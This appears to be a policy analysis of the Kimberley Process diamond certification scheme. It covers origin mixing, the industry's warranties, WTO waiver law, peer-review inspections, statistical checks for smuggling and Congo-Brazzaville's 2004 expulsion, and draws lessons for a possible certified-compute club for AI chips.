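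Certificates lose the most information when dealers mix stones from different countries. Suppose an Antwerp dealer imports one parcel from Angola, one from Canada and one from the Democratic Republic of Congo. He sorts the stones by size and quality, because cutters want to buy similar stones together, and sells the small ones as a single lot to a factory in India. Each import certificate named a country, but the new certificate can describe the lot as mixed. Trading hubs can issue such certificates without limit, which IPIS objects to. According to ODI, a British development think tank, even the best diamond expert cannot tell the stones apart by origin once dealers have mixed them.

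The EU offices keep the original import certificates for at least three years, so an investigator with access to the dealer's stock records might be able to trace diamonds back to those certificates, but the factory in India cannot. Sellers of conflict diamonds and Russian diamonds both benefit from this gap, which later led the EU to demand that certificates list every mining country.

### The industry's warranties

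The industry's System of Warranties applies to rough diamonds, polished diamonds and jewellery, and it includes sales within a country, which the certificate does not cover. In the original invoice declaration, the seller guaranteed that the diamonds were conflict-free "based on personal knowledge and/or written guarantees" from the supplier. Most sellers have no personal knowledge of the mine, so they depend on the supplier's guarantee. The World Diamond Council's *System of Warranties* describes a chain in which each seller relies on the integrity of the previous statement. A false statement at the start will pass through the whole chain, and every later seller can repeat it in good faith.

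The warranties also affect the government certificate. Before an EU office certifies an export, the exporter must provide "conclusive evidence" that the stones entered the EU lawfully, normally documents going back to the import certificate. But if the exporter belongs to one of four approved diamond exchanges in Antwerp, the EU's main diamond centre, the office may accept a signed declaration instead. The European Commission calls this a "fast track" and denies that it hands government duties to the industry. The exchanges must expel members who seriously break the rules, independent auditors must certify the members' records, and officials make random checks of the companies' audits. These safeguards are stricter than those in the founding document, which mentions independent auditors only as part of a voluntary system.

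In 2021 the industry expanded the declaration to cover human and labour rights, corruption and money laundering. The World Diamond Council's *WDC marks UN's International Day of Peace* (2021) explains that companies must also complete an online self-assessment once a year. After a transition period, described in Nkomfe's *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing* (2026), the new declaration became the only valid one on 21 September 2026. It covers many abuses that the certificate does not, but companies that lie on their invoices could presumably also lie in the self-assessment.

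The simplest way for a smuggler to evade the scheme is to have the stones polished, since polished diamonds need no certificate. The US Congress anticipated this and asked the President to report each year on any evidence that people were cutting stones for this purpose. Global Witness found that three non-participants, Congo-Brazzaville, Uganda and Zambia, had exported $4.7 million of polished diamonds to the scheme's trading centres from 2004 to 2006. It proposed that factories record how much rough diamond they receive, how much polished diamond they produce and how much is left over, so that auditors could look for stones with no recorded source. The scheme's founding document contains no such recommendation.

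### What does exclusion cost?

These weak points affect the scheme's incentives as well as its controls. The earlier comparison of a country's lost profit with its cost of compliance assumed that a country shut out of the club could not sell its diamonds elsewhere. A country or trader with access to smugglers may still be able to. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers and does not come from any study of the diamond trade.

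Let *V* be the yearly value of a country's rough diamonds at the prices club members pay. After exclusion, the country can sell to buyers outside the club at a discount *d*, or it can pass the stones off as another member's goods at a cost of *l* for each dollar's worth. That cost would include smugglers' fees, bribes, false papers and expected losses from seizures. A seller who cares only about money will choose the cheaper route, so the cost of exclusion is roughly:

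*V* × the smaller of *d* and *l*

Suppose an excluded seller has stones worth *V* = $100 million. Selling them outside the club at a discount of *d* = 30 percent would cost the seller $30 million, while laundering them at *l* = 10 percent of their value would cost $10 million. The seller would choose laundering, so exclusion costs about $10 million, a third of the loss from selling at the discount.

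If the members persuade more outside buyers to refuse the stones and the discount rises to 60 percent, exclusion still costs $10 million, because the seller would launder the stones rather than sell to outside buyers. If the members instead improve their checks on origin and double the cost of laundering to 20 percent, exclusion costs $20 million. That would make compliance worthwhile for a country whose controls cost $15 million a year. Once *l* passes 30 percent, further checks don't raise the cost of exclusion unless the discount rises too.

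The biggest simplification is treating *l* as fixed. A few thousand carats can be passed off as a neighbour's output, but Botswana exported 22.1 million carats in 2025, and no neighbour could plausibly claim that many. Laundering would get more expensive as the quantity grew, so a large producer would have to sell much of its output at the outside discount. The threat of exclusion is probably weakest for countries with small, scattered diggings, which are also where armed groups can most easily take a share.

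The model also assumes that exclusion is certain. If a country thinks breaking the rules carries only a one-in-four chance of exclusion, the expected cost in the first example falls from $10 million to $2.5 million. But the model leaves out prison sentences for traders, damage to a country's reputation and the sales it would lose if mines closed, all of which would discourage breaking the rules.

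Excluding a country can also harm people who did not break the rules. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, a 2025 study based on interviews with miners, traders and officials, found that the embargo there had often harmed artisanal miners. Buyers who have to pay smugglers can offer diggers less for their stones, while a government that collects little tax from those diggers may be barely affected.

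## Is a ban on trade with non-members lawful under world trade rules?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has never ruled on this question, because no country has brought a case. The ban on trade with outsiders appears to break three articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on trade in goods. Since 2003, WTO members have covered the ban with a waiver, which temporarily excuses a measure from specified trade obligations. The current waiver runs until the end of 2030. Lawyers still disagree about whether the scheme needed one. Their arguments matter for AI chips because a club that excluded a large WTO member would have little chance of getting a waiver.

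### The three rules

Congo-Brazzaville was a WTO member when the Kimberley Process expelled it in 2004. The EU then had to refuse its rough diamonds while still importing Botswana's. Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of the GATT, a member that gives an advantage to one country's goods must give it to the same goods from every other member. A ban on one country's diamonds breaks this rule unless an exception applies.

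Article XI lets members charge tariffs but generally forbids them to prohibit or ration imports and exports. Where a restriction is still lawful, Article XIII requires a member that bars or rations a product from one country to treat that product from all other countries in a similar way. An exception to Article XI alone would therefore not make the diamond ban lawful, because the EU would still have to justify refusing Congolese stones while accepting Botswanan ones.

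The certificate requirement also restricts trade among participants, since it blocks any parcel without a certificate. Most negotiators seem to have thought this restriction lawful, according to the legal scholar Feichtner's *The Waiver Power of the WTO* (2008), and the waiver does not cover it. Another scholar, Tracey Price, argued that Article XI does not apply to restrictions that countries have agreed among themselves. In any case, a participant could hardly complain about a rule it had accepted, unlike a non-member, which had never agreed to it.

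### The waiver and its extensions

Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone asked for the waiver on 11 November 2002, six days after governments adopted the scheme at Interlaken. They wanted "legal certainty", according to IDEX Online, which had been calling the ban illegal. Seven more WTO members later joined the request, including the United States, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

The WTO's council for trade in goods approved the waiver by consensus in February 2003. JCK reported that the council cited "the extraordinary humanitarian nature of this issue". The General Council, which acts for the whole membership between ministerial conferences, adopted the waiver on 15 May.

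The decision suspends the first paragraphs of Articles I, XI and XIII for measures necessary to stop trade in rough diamonds with non-participants and consistent with the scheme. It protects the members listed in its annex and any other WTO member that gives notice that it wants to be covered. A WTO member that believes the ban unduly deprives it of trade benefits can ask for consultations, and if these fail, it can take the matter to the General Council, which makes recommendations. It can still use the WTO's ordinary dispute procedure.

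WTO rules require an end date for every waiver and a yearly review of any that lasts longer than a year. Members have extended the Kimberley Process waiver four times.

| Decision adopted | Waiver runs until |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2003 (effective from 1 January 2003) | 31 December 2006 |
| 15 December 2006 | 31 December 2012 |
| December 2012 | 31 December 2018 |
| 26 July 2018 | 31 December 2024 |
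| 16 December 2024 | 31 December 2030 |

In 2003 IDEX Online predicted that conflict diamonds would "surely" no longer be a problem by the end of 2006. It expected governments to keep the Kimberley Process anyway, because the scheme made the diamond trade more transparent.

The General Council last extended the waiver fifteen days before it was due to expire. According to the WTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the extension lasts six years and names 21 members as beneficiaries, counting the EU as one. Russia and Ukraine are both on the list, although Canada condemned Russia's "illegal war of aggression" at the same meeting, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024). China, Botswana and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list. The first two waiver decisions let other members join by giving notice, so the list probably leaves out some countries that rely on the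 waiver.

If the waiver had lapsed, the United States might have had to stop enforcing its ban, because the Clean Diamond Trade Act depends on it. The President has to certify to Congress that a waiver is in effect. George W. Bush first did so in July 2003, in a letter printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003).

Other governments cite the waiver when they report their trade restrictions to the WTO. Britain did so in September 2026 (WTO, 2026), but gave the number of the 2018 decision instead of the current one. The EU's entry (WTO, 2024) cites the waiver "inter alia" (among other things), which leaves room for other defences.

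### Did the scheme need a waiver?

The EU and Switzerland maintained in 2003 that their bans were lawful without a waiver, but both gave notice that they wanted to be covered by it. The preamble to the waiver decision gives legal certainty as the reason for the waiver and leaves open whether the ban complies with WTO rules.

Most of the scholars Feichtner surveyed agreed with the EU. Price, Joost Pauwelyn and Krista Nadakavukaren Schefer thought the GATT's general exceptions in Article XX or its security exceptions in Article XXI would justify the ban.

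The best argument for the ban is probably public morals. Article XX(a) allows measures "necessary to protect public morals". In a case about online gambling, a WTO panel defined public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong conduct. Many Europeans would think it wrong to buy a ring that had helped to pay for a massacre. *Diamonds on the Souls of Her Shoes* (2007), an article in an American law journal, also defends the ban on moral grounds.

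This argument makes it easier to show that the ban is necessary, because refusing conflict diamonds at the border directly keeps Europeans from buying them. If the ban's purpose is instead to save lives in Angola, its defenders have to show that buying diamonds in Antwerp helps rebels buy rifles.

Article XX also requires that a measure not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail. Pauwelyn argued that the Kimberley scheme met this condition because any willing country could join. He relied on a 1998 case in which the United States had refused shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as it required. The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, objected partly because the United States had imposed its rules without seriously trying to negotiate with all the countries affected. The Kimberley rules, by contrast, came out of long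 talks among dozens of governments.

Feichtner did not think openness was enough to make the ban lawful. A country outside the scheme might have no rebels and a reliable certificate of its own, but the ban gives it no chance to prove its diamonds are clean. She also pointed out that the main reason for a total ban is to persuade countries to join. Wide membership of a certification scheme is not one of the aims that can justify a trade restriction under Article XX.

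The import ban could probably survive this objection, because rebels can smuggle stones into a peaceful neighbour, and importers would have little reason to trust a certificate from a country whose controls no member had inspected. The export ban is harder to defend, since it mainly serves to pressure countries to join.

The security exceptions fit the diamond trade ban less well. Article XXI(c) covers action a country takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace. Pauwelyn thought it applied, but Feichtner answered that the UN had only encouraged states to set up the scheme, not obliged them to join. Pauwelyn also relied on Article XXI(b), which protects a country's essential security. Feichtner and Kevin Gray doubted that this exception covered European measures against wars in Africa.

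Scholars also disagreed about whether governments should have requested a waiver. Pauwelyn asked in the title of an article on the waiver whether the WTO had a "superiority complex", since asking for permission can imply that trade law outranks other international agreements. Feichtner saw an advantage in the request, because it let governments weigh peace against trade openly instead of leaving that choice to trade judges.

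### Would the same rules allow a chip club?

A certified-compute club would mainly restrict exports. Article XI of the GATT forbids export bans as well as import bans, and Articles I and XIII also cover exports. If the United States and Taiwan sold AI chips to Japan but refused to sell them to Brazil because it had not joined, Brazil could complain under all three articles. A refusal to rent out computing power would fall under the WTO's separate agreement on services, which has its own equal-treatment rule and a similar security exception.

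Article XX might help a chip club more than it helps the diamond scheme. It allows measures necessary to protect human life, but Feichtner doubted that this let Europe act to protect people in other countries. A chip exporter could argue that it was protecting its own population, for example from cyberattacks on hospitals. But a non-member such as Brazil could offer to let the club inspect a particular data centre. If the club refused because it wanted Brazil's government to join, it would face the objection Feichtner raised about diamonds. Accepting the offer would improve the club's legal position but give governments less reason to join.

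Governments that restrict chip exports usually rely on national security instead. Article XXI(b) lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in three situations. One concerns nuclear materials. The other two, which are more useful for chips, cover trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and measures taken during war or another "emergency in international relations".

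In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel rejected the long-standing US argument that each country is the only judge of its own security claims. It held that panels must decide for themselves whether an emergency exists. A country invoking the security exception may define its own security interests in good faith, and its measures need only be a plausible way to protect them. Later panels also reviewed security claims, accepting some and rejecting others.

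| Ruling | Measure | Did the security exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine v. Russia, 2019 | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Yes, because of the conflict between the two countries |
| Qatar v. Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Steps affecting a Qatari broadcaster | Yes for denying it Saudi lawyers; no for failing to prosecute pirates of its broadcasts |
| China and others v. United States, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | No, because there was no sufficiently grave emergency |
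| Hong Kong v. United States, 2022 | A rule that Hong Kong goods carry the label "China" | No, because tensions had not reached the required gravity |

These cases were decided under the emergency clause, so they give little guidance on how far the military-supply clause reaches. That clause is probably the better defence for a ban on chip sales to a military rival, because the same chips can run civilian services and help design weapons. It would be a poor defence for refusing to sell to Brazil, unless there was evidence that chips sold there were reaching a foreign army. The security exception therefore suits an embargo on a named adversary better than a club rule that shuts out friendly countries until they join.

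China could have tested the military-supply argument. On 12 December 2022 it filed a WTO complaint against the chip export controls that the United States had introduced that October. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to settle national security questions. The complaint began with compulsory consultations, and China could have asked for a panel after 60 days, but by the middle of 2025 it had not done so.

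### A court without appeals

Even if China had won, it might have gained little. WTO members adopt a panel's report almost automatically unless one side appeals. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear a case, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A losing country can therefore appeal to stop the report from becoming binding, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. The United States appealed in this way after losing the 2022 cases on metals and Hong Kong labels.

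WTO members had promised to restore a fully working dispute system by the end of 2024. The WTO reported that they missed the deadline, although they had a draft on how to reform appeals. A year later, many members were still warning that the organisation could not be truly reformed without fixing dispute settlement (Kanth, 2025, *WTO: Little progress at year-end GC meeting*).

Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals in the meantime. Global Affairs Canada describes this arrangement as binding and invites every member to join. China, the EU and Japan belong to it, but the United States does not. The members of a chip club would therefore face different legal risks. China could pursue a case against Japan to a binding result, while the United States could block a similar case against itself by appealing.

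### Wide assent or a claim by one state

WTO rules require three-quarters of members, currently 125 of 166, to support a waiver. But members agreed in 1995 to seek consensus first, and by 2008 they were granting every waiver that way, according to Feichtner. Any member present can therefore block a waiver by objecting, unless the others break with custom and call a vote.

One objection can keep an agreement out of the WTO's rulebook. More than three-quarters of the members backed a recent agreement to make foreign investment easier and asked to add it to the rulebook. In December 2023 Canada accused India of "unilaterally holding up progress", according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2023), and the WTO reported in 2025 that there was still no consensus.

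Governments, including the United States, still ask for waivers. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) shows that in July 2026 the EU was preparing its position on an American waiver request concerning trade preferences for African countries. Such preferences do little harm to other members. The diamond waiver was also fairly easy to grant, because most of the trade was already inside the scheme and no major power stood to lose by it. A waiver for a chip club that excluded China would need either China's acquiescence or a vote, which would break with decades of practice.

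A government that makes a security claim can act at once without other members' permission, and its measures have no expiry date or yearly review by those members. But it gives up the legal certainty that the diamond countries wanted, and it can justify only its own measures. If ten countries formed a chip club, each would have to explain why selling chips to Brazil threatened its own security. An excluded country could respond with its own security claim, for example to justify withholding minerals that chipmakers need.

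## How does the scheme check that its members comply?

Members of the Kimberley Process check one another because the scheme has no inspectors of its own. Each government writes a yearly report on its controls and submits statistics on its production and trade. Every few years, a team of experts from other governments, the diamond industry and civil society also visits, but only if the government agrees.

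### Annual reports

Participants must report by 31 March on how they applied the scheme in the previous year. In *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, an article for the World Diamond Council, Benson explains that the Working Group on Monitoring reads each report alongside the country's statistics and sends the plenary a summary of its findings.

Canada chaired the scheme in 2004, and its UN ambassador sent the General Assembly an account of the first full round of annual reports. According to *Letter dated 24 November 2004 from the Permanent Representative of Canada* (Rock, 2004), 33 of the 45 reports for 2003 met the deadline and the others arrived later. The working group put the answers in a grid, which helped it spot problems that several countries shared. Some reports are public. The Kimberley Process' *Namibia* page, for example, lists one for every year from 2004 to 2025.

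Other members can learn from a country's report whether it has passed the right law and which office signs its certificates. They are less likely to learn whether officials take bribes, since a government that tolerates smuggling is unlikely to say so. Governments are more forthcoming when someone else is breaking the rules. In 2004 Ivory Coast's mining minister told the chair that he believed diamonds were being mined in rebel-held territory. He had good reason to report it, because those diamonds were helping his government's enemies.

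### What members must publish

Under the founding document, participants should publish import and export figures every quarter and production figures every six months, in both carats and dollars. They should also publish the number of certificates they issued and received. The original deadline was two months after the end of each period, but in 2003 the members extended it to three months.

The public waits longer for the figures, because the Kimberley Process publishes them in its *Public Statistics Area* about six months after each year ends. A parcel shipped in January 2025 first appeared in the public totals in June 2026.

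Collecting the figures was hard at first. In late 2004 Guinea, Laos, Malaysia, Sierra Leone and Vietnam had still not sent data in a form the statisticians could enter in their database. Russia's data were substantially incomplete because its production and trade figures were still state secrets, and a law to release them was waiting for the president's signature. Rock described some submissions as "simply incomprehensible and unusable".

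The US Census Bureau has chaired the Working Group on Statistics since 2009. According to Benson's *Revealing the dark side of the moon*, the bureau built the statistics website and developed methods for finding anomalies. A country that repeatedly fails to report can be suspended or expelled.

### The balance test

The simplest way to look for smuggling is to check whether a country could have had the diamonds it exported. For any period:

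*production + imports − exports − increase in stocks = rough diamonds used at home*

Home use means stones that local factories polish or grind up for industry. If the figure for home use is negative, more diamonds left the country than it can account for, perhaps because smugglers brought some in. If the figure is larger than local factories could have handled, smugglers may have taken some out.

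The table applies this test to six countries, using 2025 figures (in thousands of carats) from the Kimberley Process's *Global Summary*. The last column does not allow for stocks.

| Country | Production | Imports | Exports | Balance before stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 15,195 | 0 | 17,056 | −1,860 |
| DR Congo | 8,913 | 0 | 9,420 | −507 |
| Botswana | 15,496 | 6,297 | 22,114 | −321 |
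| Lebanon | 0 | 4,802 | 5,036 | −234 |
| Tanzania | 374 | 0 | 374 | 0 |
| Guyana | 37 | 0 | 37 | 0 |

In 2025 Angola exported 1.86 million carats more than it mined. The extra stones could all have come from stock, because in 2024 it mined 14.0 million carats and exported only 10.1 million, according to the Kimberley Process. Lebanon, which has no recorded production, may also have sold stones left over from earlier years. Outsiders cannot confirm either explanation, because the published tables have no figures for stocks and the founding document has no provision for reporting them.

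The zeros for Tanzania and Guyana are probably the least informative results in the table. Each country's production and exports match to the hundredth of a carat and to the cent in both halves of the year. It is hard to believe that every stone was exported in the same half-year it was mined. More likely, officials copied the production figure from the export records, in which case the test can never find anything. If a dealer in Guyana exported smuggled Venezuelan stones as Guyanese, the stones would add the same amount to both columns and the balance would still be zero.

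Errors in the scheme's statistics can be larger than any plausible amount of smuggling. The scheme first published Botswana's 2024 production as 28.2 million carats. Rapaport's *Russia Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2025 for Third Year* (2026) gives it as 18.1 million, presumably after a revision. If the trade figures are left as first published, this change reduces Botswana's balance for 2024 from 14.2 million carats to about 4.1 million. The difference of about 10.1 million carats is more than the Democratic Republic of Congo mined in 2025.

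### The matching test

An analyst can also compare the two ends of each journey, since the diamonds that exporting countries record as leaving should equal those that importing countries record as arriving. The published tables give each country's totals without naming its trading partners, so outsiders can apply this test only to the world as a whole. These are the Kimberley Process totals for 2025:

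| | Exports | Imports | Imports minus exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carats | 264,120,913 | 263,649,447 | −471,466 (−0.2%) |
| Value, US$ million | 25,279 | 25,604 | +325 (+1.3%) |
| Certificates | 30,583 | 30,469 | −114 (−0.4%) |

The weights agree closely, and timing may explain part of the difference, because a parcel that leaves Luanda on 30 December can reach Dubai in January. But larger quarterly gaps cancel out in the annual total. Exports exceeded imports by 674,000 carats in the first quarter, while imports exceeded exports by 402,000 carats in the fourth.

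Imports and exports matched less closely in other years. In 2024 imports were 2.5 million carats higher than exports, according to the Kimberley Process, and in 2021 they were 9.9 million carats (2.4 percent) lower.

Even the small gap in 2025 was nearly four times Sierra Leone's output in carats that year, so a global total is too coarse to reveal the loss of diamonds from a small war zone. Governments can find forgeries and missing parcels by comparing individual certificates with their trading partners.

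The gap in value has different causes. Customs offices commonly add freight and insurance to the value of imports, so the same goods tend to be recorded at a higher value as imports than as exports. To avoid this, the plenary told participants to take their trade figures from the certificates. If everyone did so, the import and export totals should nearly match. The remaining gap of $325 million suggests that some officials still revalue parcels or use other records.

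The matching test does not detect underpriced sales to an affiliate in Dubai, a form of transfer pricing. Suppose a mining company declares stones worth $100 at $70. The mining country and the UAE both record $70. The affiliate then sells the stones to India for $100, and the UAE and India both record $100. Every figure matches, although the mining country has lost tax on $30 of profit. The balance test doesn't catch this either, because it counts carats.

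Average prices might reveal smuggling, but sorting changes them too. In 2025 India imported stones at an average of $104 a carat and exported others at $39, probably because its factories kept the better ones for cutting. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the average export price rose from $4.67 a carat in the first quarter to $8.91 in the fourth. Smugglers mixing in better foreign stones could have caused the rise, but so could a new valuer or a change in which mines were selling.

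Neither test is good at detecting the smuggling the scheme was meant to stop. If a rebel's diamond is smuggled into a neighbouring country and gets a genuine certificate as that country's own output, the export and import records for its later journey will match. Global Witness concluded in 2007 that the scheme's statistics could not consistently expose leaks. It wanted members to compare them regularly with UN trade figures and to pay for independent analysis. The scheme's figures still help guide inspectors, who can ask to see the stock that supposedly explains a gap.

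### The argument over inspections

The founding document provided for inspections only when there were credible signs of significant non-compliance. Even then, the suspected country had to consent to the inspection and agree to its size, members, terms and timing. Campaigners said this made the scheme toothless. According to IMPACT's *Sun City Progress* (2003), the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), a congressional watchdog, supported their position.

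The members discussed how to monitor compliance at their October 2003 plenary in Sun City, South Africa. Countries including India, Australia, China and Zimbabwe lobbied against any monitoring beyond annual reports, according to the Mail & Guardian. South Africa, the United States, the European Union and Canada wanted peer review. Amnesty International's *Scheme to End the Trade in Conflict Diamonds* (2003) reported that campaigners, several governments and the World Diamond Council proposed regular monitoring that could have covered every member within four years.

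The plenary settled on voluntary visits. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review*, the reasoning was that a country under suspicion would ask for a visit to clear its name. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness called the outcome "a step in the right direction".

The decision distinguished between two kinds of inspection: routine review visits, which take place at the participant's invitation, and review missions, which respond to credible signs of serious non-compliance. The chair decides whether to send a mission, on the advice of the Working Group on Monitoring, but the country concerned must consent. A review mission led to the Republic of Congo's removal in 2004, and others later examined Zimbabwe's Marange diamond fields.

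### How a review visit works

Members revised the rules in 2006 and again in 2019. According to Benson, governments and observers now nominate experts each year, and the organisers choose a team from that list. A team normally has about five people from governments, industry and civil society, with no more than two from any one participant or observer. The leader should have taken part in earlier inspections and ideally speaks the host's official language.

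The visit usually fits within a working week. In a trading country, the team can concentrate on customs offices and dealers. A mining country takes longer to cover because the mines may be far apart, and the team sometimes splits up for field trips. If the country has hosted a team before, the new team must check what it did about the earlier recommendations.

This follow-up was missing from some of the early visits. The scheme told the UN General Assembly (2006) that it was trying to make visits part of a sustained process instead of "one-off" events. Smillie (2010), a former insider, still included a chapter on monitoring and follow-up in *Paddles for Kimberley*, a paper he wrote for a reform workshop in Tel Aviv. He warned that unresolved problems threatened to destroy the scheme.

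### How often do inspectors come?

Review visits began in March 2004. By October, teams had visited eight participants: the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Botswana, Mauritius, South Africa, Lesotho, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Together these mined nearly half the world's diamonds. Another 25 had said they were willing to receive a visit, and only ten, including China, Japan and Namibia, had not yet done so.

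The Kimberley Process' *Working Group on Monitoring* page gives no total for visits since then. The current rules call for a visit to each participant at least every five years. Fourteen of the 60 participants reported no diamond production or trade in 2025, and visiting the other 46 every five years would take about nine visits a year. The working group completed six visit reports in 2026. If that year was typical, the scheme is falling behind its timetable, but one year's figure is weak evidence.

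Five years is also a long time given how fast the diamond trade can change. A rebel group could take over a digging area, sell its stones for several years and lose the area between two routine visits. Members would have to notice the problem from other evidence and persuade the government to accept a mission.

### Closed reports

After a review mission, the team has three weeks to send its report to the chair and the country it reviewed. The report and the country's comments then go on a members-only section of the scheme's website. Under the founding document, participants and observers should "observe strict confidentiality" about compliance matters.

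Members also receive the reports on routine visits, but the public almost never sees the recommendations unless the plenary includes them in its closing statement. The monitoring group used to post short summaries of its conference calls. In one from July 2012, it mentioned a review of Lebanon that month and concerns about fraudulent certificates and suspicious shipments. The latest summary on its page is from March 2013.

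Benson defends the secrecy by arguing that people speak more openly in private and that the aim is to get results, not to "name and shame". He says most countries have accepted the programmes that inspectors recommended, even if unenthusiastically, because they could not afford to lose access to the legitimate market.

This is plausible, since a mining official may be more willing to show visitors a weak border post if their report will stay confidential. But secrecy also makes Benson's claim about results hard to check. A jeweller or a bank that wants to know whether a country fixed its controls has to rely on the members' word, and those members may not want to disrupt the trade. Civil society experts serve on the teams and see the evidence too, but the same confidentiality rule applies to them. The scheme could probably publish its recommendations without losing much candour if it first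 gave the country time to act on them.

### Would an inspectorate have been better?

The main defence of peer review is that several important countries would have refused anything stricter. India, for example, bought 40 percent of the carats that participants imported in 2025. Losing India over inspections would have left a huge market open to uncertified stones.

The opponents of monitoring became more involved over time. Zimbabwe hosted a review visit within a year of the Sun City meeting. India joined the monitoring group in 2004, China in 2007, Australia in 2009 and Zimbabwe in 2012. They probably would not all have accepted foreign inspectors with a right of entry in 2003. But membership also gave them influence over how the group judged other countries, and eventually themselves, so their participation doesn't prove that they had come to favour strict checks.

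The defence explains the original bargain better than it justifies the present rules. In 2003 the members could have adopted the plan to monitor every country within four years, a middle option between purely voluntary visits and an inspectorate. The five-year cycle has since moved the scheme close to that plan, apparently without driving away the countries that had objected. They might accept further steps, such as publishing recommendations, but one unwilling government could block any of them.

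### The secretariat and digital certificates

The permanent secretariat that opened in Botswana in 2024 still does administrative work and does not carry out inspections. The original plan was for it to have four staff and take over the statistics from the US Census Bureau about three years after opening. In June 2026 the Kimberley Process website listed a tender to rebuild the statistics site, so the work was still under way.

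*What We Saw this Week was the Kimberley Process at its Best*, from India's gem and jewellery export council (GJEPC), reported that members had to deal with a funding challenge at the secretariat when they met in Mumbai in 2026. They agreed on the secretariat's funding in New Delhi that December.

Digital certificates could improve monitoring more than a small office can. In November 2024 the United Arab Emirates, then chair, presented a trial version that uses a blockchain, a shared record in which later changes are easy to detect. GJEPC's *WDC Drives Digitisation in the Kimberley Process* (2024) describes certificates with QR codes that can list several mining countries for one parcel. The Emirates offered the system free to every participant.

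If all members used it, an importing office could check a certificate against the issuer's record as soon as a parcel arrived. Statisticians could match exports and imports within days and ask about a missing parcel while the dealer still had the stones. Listing every mining country would also preserve information that is lost when a parcel is labelled "mixed origin".

The system was still not a requirement at the end of 2026. In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, Bin Sulayem (2025) said that "digital integrity" had improved during 2025. According to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, India's aims as the next chair included digital certification, but none of the four decisions that IANS reported from New Delhi concerned it.

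A digital certificate would be harder to forge, but the first entry in the record could still be false. If an official in a mining country accepts a smuggler's false account of where his diamonds came from, the system will preserve it as securely as a true one.

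## What happened when countries were suspended?

Suspension worked best against the Republic of Congo (Congo-Brazzaville). The Kimberley Process expelled it in July 2004 for exporting about a hundred times as many diamonds as it could mine, and much of the smuggled trade seems to have moved into legal channels within weeks. Exclusion achieved less in the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire, where rebels held many of the mines. It achieved least in Venezuela, where the government promised to halt the trade but let the smuggling continue.

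### How Congo-Brazzaville joined

Congo-Brazzaville lies across the Congo River from the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), one of the world's largest diamond producers. Smugglers had long carried diamonds from the DRC to Congo-Brazzaville, where taxes were lower and export controls weaker. Belgium recorded imports of 7.6 million carats from Congo-Brazzaville in 1996 and 5.4 million in 2001. The country could not have mined nearly that much, according to Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamonds and Human Security* (2009).

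The scheme admitted it anyway in March 2003. Global Witness pointed out that applicants only had to pass the right regulations, and nobody checked whether officials enforced them. Membership probably made smuggling easier, because the smugglers' stones now travelled with genuine certificates. Balint-Kurti reports in *Smuggled African diamonds entering market through UAE and Switzerland, investigators say* that Swiss officials could see that the parcels were undervalued but said they could not refuse them if the certificates were correct.

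For 2003, the country reported exports of 4.7 million carats but no production and no imports, so its trade statistics accounted for none of the diamonds it exported. Other Facets (2005), Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter, described such anomalies as central to the decision to remove the country.

### The inspection

A review mission visited from 31 May to 4 June 2004, with the government's consent. Abbey Chikane, a South African who had chaired the scheme, led the mission. His team included experts from Canada, Israel, the World Diamond Council and Partnership Africa Canada, according to OODA Loop (2004).

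The government told the inspectors that all its diamonds came from within the country, mainly from the Likouala region. The inspectors chartered an aircraft and searched for several hours, but found no mining there. Other Facets (2004) put the country's capacity at 55,000 carats a year.

The inspectors put exports at 5.2 million carats a year in a confidential report obtained by the Associated Press. Most shipments had gone through Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates, avoiding the stricter checks in Antwerp. The gem-quality stones in Switzerland had an average declared value of 98 cents a carat, compared with a market average of $75.90 (Balint-Kurti, 2004, *Congo Suspended From World*).

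The inspectors concluded that nobody could guarantee the diamonds were conflict-free, but they did not prove that any rebel group had profited. Requiring a guarantee was a much easier standard to apply than tracing money to an army, because the government had to explain its own exports and could not.

The government's explanations also contradicted each other. Just after the visit, the mining minister, Philippe Mvouo, said that smugglers were bringing diamonds into the country and that neither his government nor other producers could stop them. "We maintain our total innocence," he added (Robinson, 2004, *Congo Confirms Cannot Stop Illegal Diamond Trafficking*).

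On 9 July the scheme's Canadian chair, Tim Martin, published a new list of participants without Congo-Brazzaville. A ministry official called the move "arbitrary" and accused the DRC and other members of conspiring against his country. But by early August, Mvouo was telling parliament that all diamond exports had stopped (Golan 2004, *RoC Bows to Kimberly Ruling, Halts Diamond Exports*). He put the lost taxes at up to $736,000 a year. That was less than 2 percent of the value of the country's declared yearly exports, so the treasury would lose little revenue by obeying. Most of the profit must have gone to the dealers and whoever protected them.

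### How a body that needs consensus expelled a member

The chair publishes the list of countries that meet the scheme's minimum requirements. After the mission found that Congo-Brazzaville did not meet them, Martin, as chair, took it off the list. This did not require a decision of the plenary, which Congo-Brazzaville could have blocked. Lebanon had been removed in the same way that April, after the scheme discovered that it had mistakenly listed Lebanon before the country passed the necessary law.

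Martin thought the evidence justified immediate expulsion, according to IDEX Online, and he did not wait for the October plenary. The World Diamond Council and Global Witness praised him, and the DRC welcomed the news. The British government also supported the expulsion and told Parliament it would consider any request from Congo-Brazzaville for technical help (Hansard, 2004).

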